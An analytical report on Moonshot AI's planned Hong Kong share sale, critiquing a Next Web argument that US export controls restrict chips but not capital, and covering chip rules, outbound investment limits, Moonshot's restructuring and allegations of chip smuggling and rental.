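# Moonshot AI's Hong Kong IPO and the gap in US export controls

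## What The Next Web argued about Moonshot's share sale

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models called Kimi, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had worked at Meta and Google, co-founded it in early 2023. Moonshot sells chatbot subscriptions and charges businesses to connect their software to its models. By June 2026 its subscription income was running at about $300 million a year, up from $200 million in April, according to *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*, a report by the technology news site The Next Web (TNW).

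In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numerical values a model acquires in training). K3 is open-weight, which means that Moonshot published the parameters and anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter the model. Moonshot said that only two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, were more capable overall, and technology shares fell around the world. Seven weeks later, on 4 September, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot was considering an initial public offering (IPO) in Hong Kong, its first sale of shares to the public. The sale might raise up to $5 billion.

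Ana Maria Constantin based an argument about American policy on the Bloomberg report in TNW's *Export controls went after China's chips*, published the same day. She argues that the US government restricted the chips Chinese AI developers need but never limited their access to capital. In her view, the chip restrictions have failed, since Moonshot trained a leading model on American chips anyway. With no limits on capital, American banks are now helping the company sell shares. She says little about which companies the US government allows to have American technology, offering only a sentence on a blacklisted Chinese competitor and a comparison with a company in Abu Dhabi. She proposes no remedy.

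### Exports, investment and the blacklist

To judge this argument, readers need to distinguish some American rules that are easy to confuse. Export controls govern which goods, software and technology companies may sell or send abroad, and to whom. The Commerce Department runs most of them through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Since 2022, these have included limits on sales to China of the most advanced processors, especially those of Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips.

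The Entity List is the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, which restricts sales to named companies. Anyone who wants to supply a listed company with American technology needs a licence, even for things that other Chinese firms can buy freely, and BIS usually refuses. Listing a company cuts it off from suppliers but does not, by itself, stop anybody from buying its shares.

Export controls determine whether an American firm may ship a server to Moonshot, but they don't cover an American fund buying a stake in the company. That purchase might fall under the outbound investment rule, which a different department, the Treasury, administers. The rule, in force since 2 January 2025, bans some US investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others.

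### The chip limits

Constantin's argument starts from the claim that the chip limits were meant to slow "exactly this". It is not quite clear what "this" refers to. The phrase directly follows her description of the share sale, under a heading about what export controls "were built to prevent", but the controls were not designed to prevent share sales. Fortune (2025) described their purpose as keeping China from making gains in AI that could benefit its military. A model as strong as K3 could plausibly count as such a gain. A stock-market listing counts only indirectly, through whatever the company does with the proceeds.

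Her evidence that the limits failed is K3. Moonshot trained it on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips obtained through the cloud service of Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. Several reports suggested the chips were H200s, powerful processors one generation behind Nvidia's newest line, Blackwell. TNW had reported in late July that Alibaba denied supplying H200s, but she leaves this out. The denial only partly weakens her case, because Alibaba did not dispute the 20,000 chips and declined to identify them.

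What K3 proves is that the limits did not stop a Chinese developer from building a very good model. Whether they slowed one down is a separate matter, and to settle it one would have to know what Moonshot could have built with as many Blackwell chips as it cared to buy. Constantin gives no such comparison, and one of her own facts counts against her. She mentions that Moonshot at one point paused subscriptions because it had run short of GPUs, the processors on which AI models train and run, and finds this an unusual problem for a lab "supposedly starved of compute". But it is the usual problem of a starved lab. A company with eager customers and growing income that cannot get enough processors looks much like a company on which chip limits are biting. (Fast-growing firms run short of hardware without any export controls too, so the episode settles little either way.)

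She also doesn't say where the chips were or on what terms Moonshot used them. TNW had raised the matter some weeks earlier. A person familiar with Moonshot told Bloomberg that the company had access to Blackwell processors in Southeast Asia, but did not specify whether it rented or bought them. TNW explained that renting is generally legal, while buying breaches US rules. It added that Chinese cloud companies had sometimes used restricted chips owned by foreign firms overseas, then leased the capacity to customers in China.

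This omission weakens Constantin's argument, which renting would have supported. She concludes that capital markets have been "quietly routing around the constraint" on chips, but she never explains how a company could use money to get past a limit on hardware. A developer with $5 billion still can't get Nvidia chips if nobody can lawfully sell them to it. It can hire engineers, cut its prices or turn to Chinese processors, on which Moonshot's competitor Zhipu AI, also known as Z.AI, already runs a whole data centre. But if the developer may rent Nvidia chips in a third country, it can turn money into computing power, roughly in proportion to how much money it has. The rental route therefore makes the case for worrying about Moonshot's share sale much stronger. It also changes that case, because the fault would then lie in what the export controls cover, regardless of who supplied the funds.

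### Hong Kong and the banks

Constantin then turns from chips to the stock market. Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese model developer, began trading in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026. She takes the dates and the prospectus figures from Kinling Lo's reporting for the news site Rest of World. Lo (2026) pointed out in *Chinese AI Unicorns Beat Silicon Valley Giants in Race to Go Public* that the two companies listed before OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still preparing their own listings. Hong Kong's retail investors applied for more than 1,000 times the shares on offer to them in each sale, according to The Bamboo Works' *Moonshot aims for meteoric valuation with a $3 billion Hong Kong IPO*.

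Constantin writes that a $5 billion sale would be several times what Zhipu and MiniMax took between them. The arithmetic is correct. Zhipu sought $560 million and MiniMax up to $539 million, about $1.1 billion together, and $5 billion is about 4.5 times that. They raised slightly more than they sought, HK$4.35 billion and HK$4.80 billion by The Bamboo Works' count, or a little under $1.2 billion in all, which lowers the multiple to a little over four. But the comparison depends heavily on Moonshot's target, which reports one day earlier had put nearer $3 billion, or about 2.7 times what the other two had sought.

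She calls $5 billion the most advanced version of a number that people were still briefing to reporters. She notes that Bloomberg's account relied on anonymous sources, that TNW had not verified the size of the sale or the list of banks, and that Moonshot had announced neither. A confidential filing is not a prospectus, the figures were unaudited, and the timing, valuation and banks could all change. Her caution was justified. According to Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies, The Wall Street Journal was still describing a "potential" IPO in mid-November, for which Moonshot was reorganising its corporate structure.

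The Next Web also does not treat demand for the shares as evidence of a sound business. Zhipu lost roughly $330 million on revenue of $27 million in the first half of 2025, or about $12 for every dollar of revenue. MiniMax lost $512 million on revenue of $53 million over nine months, or nearly $10 for every dollar.

Constantin's side argument about competition is weaker. She argues that Moonshot charges far less than American developers, and that Chinese companies, by listing first, give investors a lower-priced comparison for valuing OpenAI and Anthropic. But TNW reported in July that Moonshot had priced K3 at about the level of Anthropic's Sonnet models, and took this as a sign that the company thought it could charge more than other Chinese developers. K3 may still be cheaper than the most expensive American models, and perhaps that is all she means. Either way, the argument is about the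 share prices of American companies and doesn't depend on US chip restrictions.

The banks carry the most weight in the piece. Bloomberg named Bank of America as overall coordinator of the sale, beside China International Capital Corporation, Germany's Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs as sponsors, the banks that bring a company to the Hong Kong exchange. For Constantin the presence of two American banks and a German one shows where the wall around Chinese AI really runs. Export controls govern what American companies may sell, she writes, and have nothing to do with what American banks may underwrite in Hong Kong. (Underwriting is a bank's work in selling a new share issue, which may include buying shares itself or promising to take those left unsold.)

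The argument conflates arranging a share sale with funding it. A bank that arranges a sale collects a fee for the service. The capital comes from whoever buys the shares, and Constantin has no information about who that would be. The buyers might be American pension funds, or they might equally be Hong Kong savers like those who rushed to buy into the January listings, in which case the sale could succeed with hardly any American capital. Underwriters can end up holding shares, so the distinction is not absolute, but the names of the banks alone do not establish that American money is going into Moonshot.

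The timing also weakens the argument. Moonshot had not sold shares to the public when K3 came out, so money from public markets cannot have got the model past the chip limits. The company had relied on private funding, including $500 million in December 2025 from a group that included Alibaba and the internet company Tencent, and a further $2 billion in May 2026, by Sacra's figures. Public markets might get K3's successor past the limits, but that is a forecast, whereas Constantin describes something that has been going on "for most of a year".

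### "The money was left alone"

Constantin's article makes two claims about capital. The stronger is the literal one, that export controls do not govern underwriting. This is correct almost by definition, because export controls cover goods, software and technology. It would be correct even if other laws barred American banks from doing business with Moonshot.

The broader claim, that "the money was left alone", does not follow from the literal one and is wrong as it stands. The Treasury's outbound investment rule, which restricts American investment in Chinese AI developers, had been in force for twenty months when the article was written. The article does not mention it. The rule has an exception for shares already trading on an exchange, which may well leave a gap for a Hong Kong listing, but the restriction still exists.

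The Bamboo Works, a publication on Chinese companies, gave nearly the opposite account of the same share sale. It says growing restrictions on Western institutions that invest in Chinese technology have widened the funding gap between Chinese and American developers. Chinese companies therefore depend on a smaller pool of domestic money from local funds, state-backed vehicles and firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, and this is why Moonshot is following Zhipu and MiniMax to Hong Kong. If this is right, Constantin was correct that Moonshot is getting around an obstacle but wrong about which one. Moonshot did have other ways to raise money, since it raised $3.5 billion privately in July, according to Sacra. Still, if the restrictions are pushing companies towards Hong Kong, they are having some effect.

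The article also leaves out American officials' threats against Moonshot by name. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and of using GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. He also accused it of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios offered no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. AI researchers disagreed about whether the two models' release dates left enough time for that.

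Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned that sanctions and additions to the Entity List "will be on the table". The two would affect a share sale differently, because an Entity List designation restricts supplies, whereas sanctions can forbid financial dealings with a company altogether. In July, TNW's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* (2026) noted that sanctions could not recall a model that anyone can download but could keep American money away from Moonshot. The September article, published six weeks later, does not mention that possibility. Its only example of political risk is Zhipu, which the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in January 2025 and which still went public a year later. Any bank or investor weighing Moonshot's shares would surely have cared more about a threat to Moonshot than about Zhipu's case.

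### The comparison with G42

Constantin compares Moonshot with G42, an AI and data-centre company in Abu Dhabi, to show how oddly the rules apply. G42 is reportedly considering selling majority ownership to American companies so that it can keep buying American chips, while Moonshot, which she calls "Beijing's equivalent", sells shares to the public with Wall Street running the sale.

In 2023 the US government extended its chip restrictions to countries including the United Arab Emirates because it feared that China might get the chips through intermediaries. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* lists the concessions G42 has made since. The company removed equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese electronics firm, after which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024 and took a board seat. By February 2026 G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system that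 would let American officials check who was using its computing clusters. In July the Commerce Department moved the Emirates into a more favoured group of countries, and G42 gained the right to buy Nvidia and AMD hardware without a licence.

That right lasts only until about April 2027. Mattone (2026) wrote in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, an analysis in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, that the condition was for G42 to become American within nine months. Bloomberg reported that it could do so through an American majority shareholder or a new company established in the US. The talks were exploratory, and G42 had not decided anything.

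The contrast is striking, but it does not support Constantin's point, because the two companies are selling different things for different ends. G42 would give up control in return for chips, while Moonshot would sell shares for cash, and the sale would not entitle it to buy Blackwell processors. The companies also differ in other ways. G42 builds data centres, is chaired by the Emirates' national security adviser, and is partly owned by a sovereign wealth fund. If a company with that backing is thinking about giving up its independence to keep its chip supply, American export controls must be much harder to get around than the rest of the article suggests.

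G42 already had prominent American investors, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, but their investment had not secured it permanent access to chips. In the Gulf, then, American officials already consider who owns a company when deciding whether it may have chips, so a policy that linked capital to hardware would not be new. The concern about G42 also involves the rental market that Constantin leaves out. Mattone reports that critics of the July terms worry that Chinese customers could end up renting the computing power G42 installs.

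### The missing remedy

Constantin does not ask Congress or the Treasury to bar American banks from underwriting Chinese AI companies, to tighten the rules on investment, or to put Moonshot on the Entity List. She also does not recommend relaxing the chip limits, which would be a natural conclusion for someone who thinks the limits have failed. A reader could accept her whole argument and support any of these policies.

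American officials were also discussing that summer how to make Chinese open models less attractive, perhaps by encouraging American companies to publish open models of their own, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted the US to embrace models like Kimi and argued that shutting China out only pushes it to build its own chips and software. Nvidia sells the chips in question, so one can discount his advice somewhat. Of these proposals, only Bessent's sanctions would have affected Moonshot's finances, and he proposed them as a punishment for stealing intellectual property.

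## Moonshot's planned Hong Kong offering

Moonshot began talking to banks about a listing in March 2026, four months before it released Kimi K3. Its investors then held their shares through an offshore holding company, a common arrangement for Chinese start-ups with foreign backers. In May, Moonshot began moving its ownership to a company registered in mainland China, and in July it sent shareholders a resolution to approve a Hong Kong listing. K3 surely raised the price of the offering, but it did not prompt it. According to unnamed people cited in *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*, the company had been preparing to list before K3 came out, and growing revenue determined the timing.

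Reports then disagreed about when Moonshot would file. An unnamed insider denied that it could file in August, according to TechNode's *Insider says report of Moonshot AI filing for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). The denial proved correct, as Moonshot filed on 2 September. The Chinese outlet LatePost first reported the filing, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*.

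Moonshot has confirmed almost none of this. The size of the sale, the valuations, the banks and the dates all come from anonymous sources. Asked about the filing, the company declined to comment and said it had nothing to disclose, according to DoNews' *月之暗面秘密递交港股A1上市申请* (2026), a brief that the Chinese news site labels as machine-written. 东方财富网's *月之暗面已完成IPO前最后一轮融资 正推进明年第一季度赴港上市* (2026), a report on the financial portal Eastmoney, includes two firmer facts: Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, wrote on social media in July that recurring revenue had multiplied since K3's release, and the company has registered a change in its legal form.

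### The filing and the approvals

Moonshot submitted an A1, the exchange's standard listing application, which includes a draft prospectus. Normally the draft goes up on the exchange's website when a company applies. Since May 2025, however, Hong Kong has let specialist technology and biotech companies keep the draft private until the exchange has considered the application at a hearing. Regulators see the same accounts either way.

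Moonshot has not yet published a prospectus, which makes it harder to work out who is investing in it. The prospectus would disclose the company's losses, main shareholders and plans for the proceeds. The final version would also name any cornerstone investors, who agree before a Hong Kong IPO to buy a fixed amount of the shares.

Moonshot needs clearance in both Hong Kong and Beijing. In Hong Kong, the exchange's listing committee decides whether the company is suitable to list, and the city's securities regulator can object. Since 2023, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) in Beijing has required mainland companies that list abroad to file with it. This is officially a registration, but the Hong Kong exchange will not hold the listing hearing until the CSRC has finished, and the CSRC may consult other ministries first. China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek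 in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026), a summary of a Fortune article, calls it approval and says that companies in strategic sectors especially need it.

One of those other agencies may already be an obstacle to the listing. Chinese authorities have reportedly opened data-security investigations involving Moonshot and its competitor DeepSeek (Kitson, 2026, *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*). Nobody has reported what the investigators are looking for or whether the investigations could delay the listing.

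### What the banks would do

The first reports of the filing did not mention Bank of America. A day later, on 4 September, 金融界's *月之暗面据悉计划今年在香港进行IPO 寻求募资至多50亿美元* (2026) carried a report that listed the bank as overall coordinator.

A sponsor in Hong Kong vouches for the company. It examines the accounts, contracts and legal position, helps draft the prospectus and answers the regulators' questions, and the regulator can fine it for poor work. An overall coordinator manages the share sale by organising the other banks, collecting investors' orders, and advising the company on the price and on how to divide the shares among investors. One bank can do both jobs. *【新股最前線】月之暗面據報完成最後一輪融資 估值500億美元 擬明年首季來港上市* (2026), from the Hong Kong Commercial Daily (香港商報), calls China International Capital Corporation, Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs the "other" sponsoring banks, which would make Bank of America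 a sponsor too.

This slightly strengthens Constantin's argument from the banks' names. An overall coordinator advises the company on which investors to accept, but does not supply the capital itself. If Bank of America has that role, its advice to Moonshot could favour Gulf or mainland Chinese funds just as well as American ones.

### How much of the company is for sale

The table shows what share of the company Moonshot would sell under the Reuters and Bloomberg figures for the offering, at the $50 billion valuation from its latest private funding round.

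| Reported size | Reported by | Share if $50 billion includes the new money | Share if $50 billion excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | Reuters | 6% | 5.7% |
| Up to $5 billion | Bloomberg | 10% | 9.1% |

If investors value Moonshot more highly at the IPO than they did in the private round, the same money will buy a smaller share. At either valuation, existing shareholders would keep at least 90% of the company, so the sale would raise cash without giving the new investors much influence.

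Moonshot's offering would be large by Hong Kong standards. Companies had raised $41.2 billion through Hong Kong IPOs in 2026 by the middle of August, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026), so a $5 billion sale would equal about an eighth of that total. The Apple supplier Luxshare had recently raised $3.1 billion in the city, about as much as Reuters expected Moonshot to raise.

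### From $10 billion to $50 billion

Moonshot's valuation rose fivefold in 2026. According to 东方财富网, three rounds in January and February took it from $10 billion to $18 billion, and a round in May took it to $20 billion. 东方财富网 lists $31.5 billion in June and $35 billion in July as separate steps, but they are probably one round. *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) described the $31.5 billion round as still closing on 22 July, and adding the $3.5 billion that Moonshot raised that month gives exactly $35 billion. The lower figure looks like the valuation before the new money, and the higher one looks like the valuation after it.

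Moonshot had set out to raise only $1 billion to $2 billion in that round, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Investors offered more than it had asked for, and the company immediately sought another round at a $50 billion valuation, again excluding the new money. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) reported the start of the new round on 5 August, and unnamed people said in early October that it had closed. The amount raised is unknown.

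Moonshot's revenue is small relative to these prices. A $50 billion valuation is about 167 times the $300 million in annual recurring revenue that Moonshot had reached in June. The company's only statement about its revenue growth is Zhang's July post about revenue multiplying. She gave no total, and the Chinese wording could refer only to revenue from business customers. DoNews' *月之暗面拟赴港沪两地上市，估值约500亿美元*, another machine-written brief, says Moonshot expects to reach $1 billion by the end of 2026. If it does, the multiple would fall to 50, which is still very high.

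Investors were valuing Moonshot's competitors similarly. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) put DeepSeek at about $74 billion and the listed company Zhipu at $66 billion. It also reported that Moonshot was discussing revenue-sharing deals under which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would offer Kimi through their cloud services. Moonshot has had trouble getting enough processors to run K3, and such deals would let it earn money from the model without supplying them all itself.

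### The existing investors

Nearly all the investors named in the press are clearly Chinese. In the May round, the delivery company Meituan, the state-owned telephone operator China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE joined Alibaba and Tencent.

The remaining two investors, the venture capital firms IDG Capital and HSG, are Chinese but have American roots. IDG Capital grew out of the venture business of an American publisher. HSG was the Chinese branch of the Silicon Valley investor Sequoia Capital until the two separated. Both run funds in dollars as well as yuan, and American institutions have invested in HSG's dollar funds. None of the named investors is an American firm, so any American money in Moonshot has mostly come indirectly, through funds like these.

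Some American money has also reached Moonshot indirectly, through its shareholders Alibaba and Tencent. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Tencent's in Hong Kong, and American pension and index funds own many of both, so a great many Americans already own a small part of Moonshot, probably without knowing it. Nobody outside the company can say how large the total American share is, because Moonshot has not published a list of shareholders.

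### Beijing's limits on foreign money

Moonshot has been taking apart an offshore structure that exists because Chinese law bars or caps foreign ownership in a list of sectors. For many internet services the cap is 50%. Start-ups got round these limits with a variable interest entity, or VIE. The founders set up a holding company abroad, typically in the Cayman Islands, and foreign investors buy shares in it. The holding company owns a subsidiary in China, which signs contracts with the business that holds the Chinese licences. The contracts give the subsidiary the profits and control of the business but no shares in it, so on paper the business remains Chinese-owned.

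Beijing tolerated offshore corporate structures for two decades. Moonshot began dismantling its own after Chinese regulators took new action, according to The Information. China Money Network says the company had to move onshore before it could apply to list.

The move affects who can invest. A dollar fund could buy into a Cayman company with few Chinese officials involved. To hold shares in a mainland company, it has to register as a foreign investor, stay under any cap for the sector and bring its dollars through China's currency controls. Beijing can also subject the investment to a security review. China could therefore turn away an American fund that had satisfied every US rule.

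Moonshot reportedly plans to keep its dollar investors through a joint venture, a mainland company owned by both Chinese and foreign shareholders. The dollar funds would exchange their offshore shares for shares in the mainland company. They would then own part of the business directly, rather than only having a claim on it through contracts. But they would be subject to Chinese company law, which bars shareholders from selling for a year after a listing. They would also need the CSRC's clearance to convert their holdings into shares that can trade in Hong Kong.

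杨 (2026), in *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构*, relayed a Financial Times report that Moonshot was also adding several state-backed investors in the hope of getting regulators' consent. DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised $7.4 billion in June, suggests how far the preference for state investors can go. Commercial investors got no votes and accepted a five-year ban on selling, while a state AI fund got votes and could sell at any time.

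It is unclear whether Moonshot has finished restructuring. Some September reports say it has, but DoNews wrote on 10 September that it had not, and the Wall Street Journal was still describing a reorganisation in mid-November. Moonshot has registered a change from a limited liability company to a joint-stock company, the only kind that can sell shares to the public under Chinese law. This shows that the mainland company is ready to list, but not that the offshore investors have moved their stakes to it.

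Moonshot faces limits on capital as well as chips, because Beijing has been putting up its own barriers to private investment in the company. The Hong Kong sale partly reverses the effect, since foreigners can generally buy a mainland company's Hong Kong-listed shares through an ordinary broker. Under Chinese rules, a foreign fund that would struggle to join a private round could probably buy the shares on the exchange. Whether US law lets Americans buy them depends on the Treasury's outbound investment rule.

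### The possible Shanghai listing

On 10 September the South China Morning Post reported, citing two unnamed people, that Moonshot was also considering a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, after the Hong Kong sale. Semafor's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026) attributed the idea to the company's need for cash and the queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. The same week, regulators had warned bankers against flooding the market with "low-quality" companies.

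Within hours of the report, an unnamed insider told a Chinese financial newspaper that it was untrue, according to DoNews' *月之暗面否认两地上市传闻* (2026). The brief is weak evidence because it includes the claim that Moonshot's recent activity did not involve preparing a share sale, although the company had reportedly applied for one eight days earlier. The insider may still be right, but Moonshot could also have discussed a Shanghai listing without deciding anything, in which case both sets of sources would have been telling the truth as they saw it.

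A Shanghai listing would be a natural step for a company in favour with the government. Companies that Beijing regards as national champions usually list on the mainland first, and DeepSeek is aiming for the STAR Market in 2027. The restructuring would also help, since a mainland joint-stock company can sell shares in both Shanghai and Hong Kong. But mainland exchanges give a company access to Chinese savings and only limited foreign money, whereas Hong Kong attracts investors from all over the world, so the more Moonshot raised in Shanghai instead of Hong Kong, the less the sale would test American policy.

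### Where the filing stands in December 2026

Moonshot's expected listing date has slipped. Reports on 4 September said the company would list before the end of 2026. By 10 September, the reported target was the first quarter of 2027. That target was unchanged in early October, when unnamed people said preliminary meetings with investors might start that month.

Conditions in Hong Kong have worsened since then. *港股IPO大撤单*, published by the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) on 10 November, describes a shift from companies rushing to apply to companies pulling out at the last moment. Hemay Pharmaceutical, a drug developer, was due to begin trading on 9 November. It postponed the listing, blaming the market, and returned investors' money, even though four Chinese fund managers had signed up as cornerstone investors. Hemay wanted to raise at most HK$1.04 billion, or about $130 million. Moonshot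 is far better known, but it needs to raise more than twenty times as much.

As of early December, Moonshot's application still appears to be pending, with no public sign of a hearing date, CSRC clearance or a prospectus. A Hong Kong application normally lapses after six months unless the company renews it. Moonshot's would lapse in early March 2027, before the end of the quarter in which it hopes to list.

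## The chips used to train Kimi K3

Money from a share sale will help Moonshot train models only if the company can use it to buy computing power, which so far has mostly meant Nvidia's processors. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, an earlier model with about a trillion parameters, on Nvidia H800s, according to the software news site InfoQ (2025). Nvidia designed the H800 to fall just within the US export limits of the time so that it could sell the chip in China. K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as K2, and the reports about K3's hardware concern more powerful chips, which Chinese companies can get legally only in certain ways.

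### The Alibaba cluster

The 20,000 Nvidia chips that Moonshot used through Alibaba's cloud make up a substantial part of all its computing power, according to TNW. Whether they are H200s is disputed. Tom's Hardware, a site about computer components, noticed that Moonshot reported testing some low-level code on an H200 in its launch post for K3. Moonshot therefore had the use of at least one H200, but it did not disclose where that chip was, and the test is only weak evidence that the 20,000 chips are H200s.

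If the cluster's 20,000 chips were H200s and training took three months, K3's training compute was roughly 6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOPs). An H200 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and developers usually get something like 40% of that in practice. The three months are a guess, and lower precision could nearly double the result, so the estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

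Alibaba, which supplied the chips, is also one of Moonshot's largest investors, and it expects the companies it backs to use its cloud. Some people at Alibaba were reportedly disappointed when K3 beat the company's own Qwen models. Fund managers who buy Moonshot's shares in Hong Kong will not have data centres to offer the company.

TNW could not establish where the 20,000 chips were. Whether the arrangement was legal depends largely on that, and on who owned them.

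### The limits since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023. BIS said the controls were meant to limit China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make its own. Nvidia responded to each round of restrictions with a weaker chip for Chinese customers. It sold them the H800 until the 2023 rules covered that chip, and then designed the H20.

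Those rules also closed a loophole through which a Chinese company could have avoided the restrictions by buying chips for a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. Since 2023 the licence requirement has covered any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the chips are going. Moonshot therefore needs a licence to buy a restricted processor for a data centre in Thailand, just as it would for one in Beijing.

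In January 2026 the US relaxed its limits on selling chips of the H200's class to China. Until then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed that it would refuse applications to sell them there. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. One condition is that an exporter may ship to China and Macau at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States. The exporter must also show that the sales will not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, to keep out prohibited parties such as companies on the Entity List.

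The cap limits H200 sales to Chinese customers, but a company with a licence may still ship nothing. The January rule therefore does not show whether Alibaba had 20,000 licensed H200s in time for K3. The timing would have been tight, since Moonshot released K3 six months after the rule and must have been running the cluster for part of that time.

If Alibaba did buy H200s under licence, it could have rented them to Moonshot, which was not on the Entity List, but not to Zhipu, which was. Alibaba might also have leased H200s from a foreign owner in another country and passed the computing power on to Moonshot, as Chinese cloud companies have sometimes done. Either arrangement would have been legal when Moonshot trained K3, but renting out chips smuggled into China would not have been.

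### The allegation about Thailand

Michael Kratsios's accusation in July concerned different chips, Nvidia's Blackwell GB300s, which the January rule left off-limits. He wrote that Moonshot had "acquired" servers with these chips and had "accessed" such chips in Thailand, "likely" to train its models. TNW reported that a government memo in May had reaffirmed the ban on selling Blackwells to Chinese companies, after officials began examining whether firms had shipped advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

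American law distinguishes between the two acts Kratsios described, acquiring servers and accessing them. Moonshot or its supplier would have needed a licence to acquire the servers, even in Thailand, but Moonshot would generally have needed no permission to access somebody else's servers there. Kratsios treated both acts as a breach of export controls and published no evidence for either. His use of "likely" also leaves open whether Moonshot used the GB300s for K3.

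An unnamed person's account to Bloomberg of access to Blackwells in Southeast Asia gives some support to the weaker half of the claim. A week after the accusation, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that the company wanted more Blackwells for its next model, which would be much larger than K3. Moonshot is unlikely to have planned a model around Blackwells without some idea of how to get them.

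Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment on the accusation. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded", according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. CTech's *The AI cold war escalates as China and U.S. clash* reported that Moonshot denied that K3 owed its performance to distillation and told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. That denial does not address the servers. China's Commerce Ministry threatened retaliation if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but it was also responding to the distillation charge.

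The Information reported that BIS confirmed in the same week that it was formally investigating whether Chinese companies like Moonshot were getting access to advanced American chips. An administration official described talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List as preliminary. In November, press reports still described the use of banned chips as a White House accusation, which suggests that BIS had not announced a finding against the company.

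### Smuggling and renting

Chip smuggling is the crime of sending a restricted chip to China, or to a Chinese company elsewhere, without the licence that American law requires. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips into China, according to Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*.

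Stan's report, based on financing documents that Bloomberg obtained, describes how such chips may have reached Moonshot. According to the documents, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips, another Blackwell model, in Qingyang, a city in western China. It rented them from Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor. Lingmeixin had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. It borrowed from a Beijing bank to pay for them, using its contract with Moonshot as security.

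Moonshot disputes the documents, denying any business relationship with the owner and saying it neither took part in nor approved the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records, which is suspicious but would also have happened if the name had been a mistake. Nobody has established how the drinks company got the servers or whether anyone had an export licence for them.

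Renting from an owner inside China would not have made smuggled servers legal. US export rules forbid anyone to buy, use or finance an item that they know was exported illegally, so a tenant or a bank that knew about the smuggling would also break them. Export controls can therefore apply to financing, but only when someone knowingly finances a particular illegal shipment, which is very different from a bank selling shares for a company's general purposes.

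Renting chips abroad was different because the chips never went to a Chinese company. A Malaysian firm could buy Nvidia processors without a licence, install them in Malaysia and sell computing time to a customer in Beijing. The customer sent its data and programs over the internet and got back a trained model. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power this way was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The main exception was for data centre operators that knew their customer would train models for weapons or military intelligence.

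The same company may both rent out computing power and divert chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A company with a legitimate rental business has a good reason to order thousands of processors, so officials can't easily tell from the order whether all of them will stay where they are supposed to.

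### The Remote Access Security Act and the November rule

Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to address the renting of chips overseas. The bill would let BIS control remote access to a restricted item as it controls the item's export. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, even if the chip had been in the same building in Malaysia for years. The bill would not oblige BIS to use this power, so its practical effect would depend on the regulations that followed.

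The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. By mid-November it had not advanced beyond the House, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. Senators were working on other proposals, including one to track AI chips and another to let Congress review licences for selling them to China. Lawler's bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

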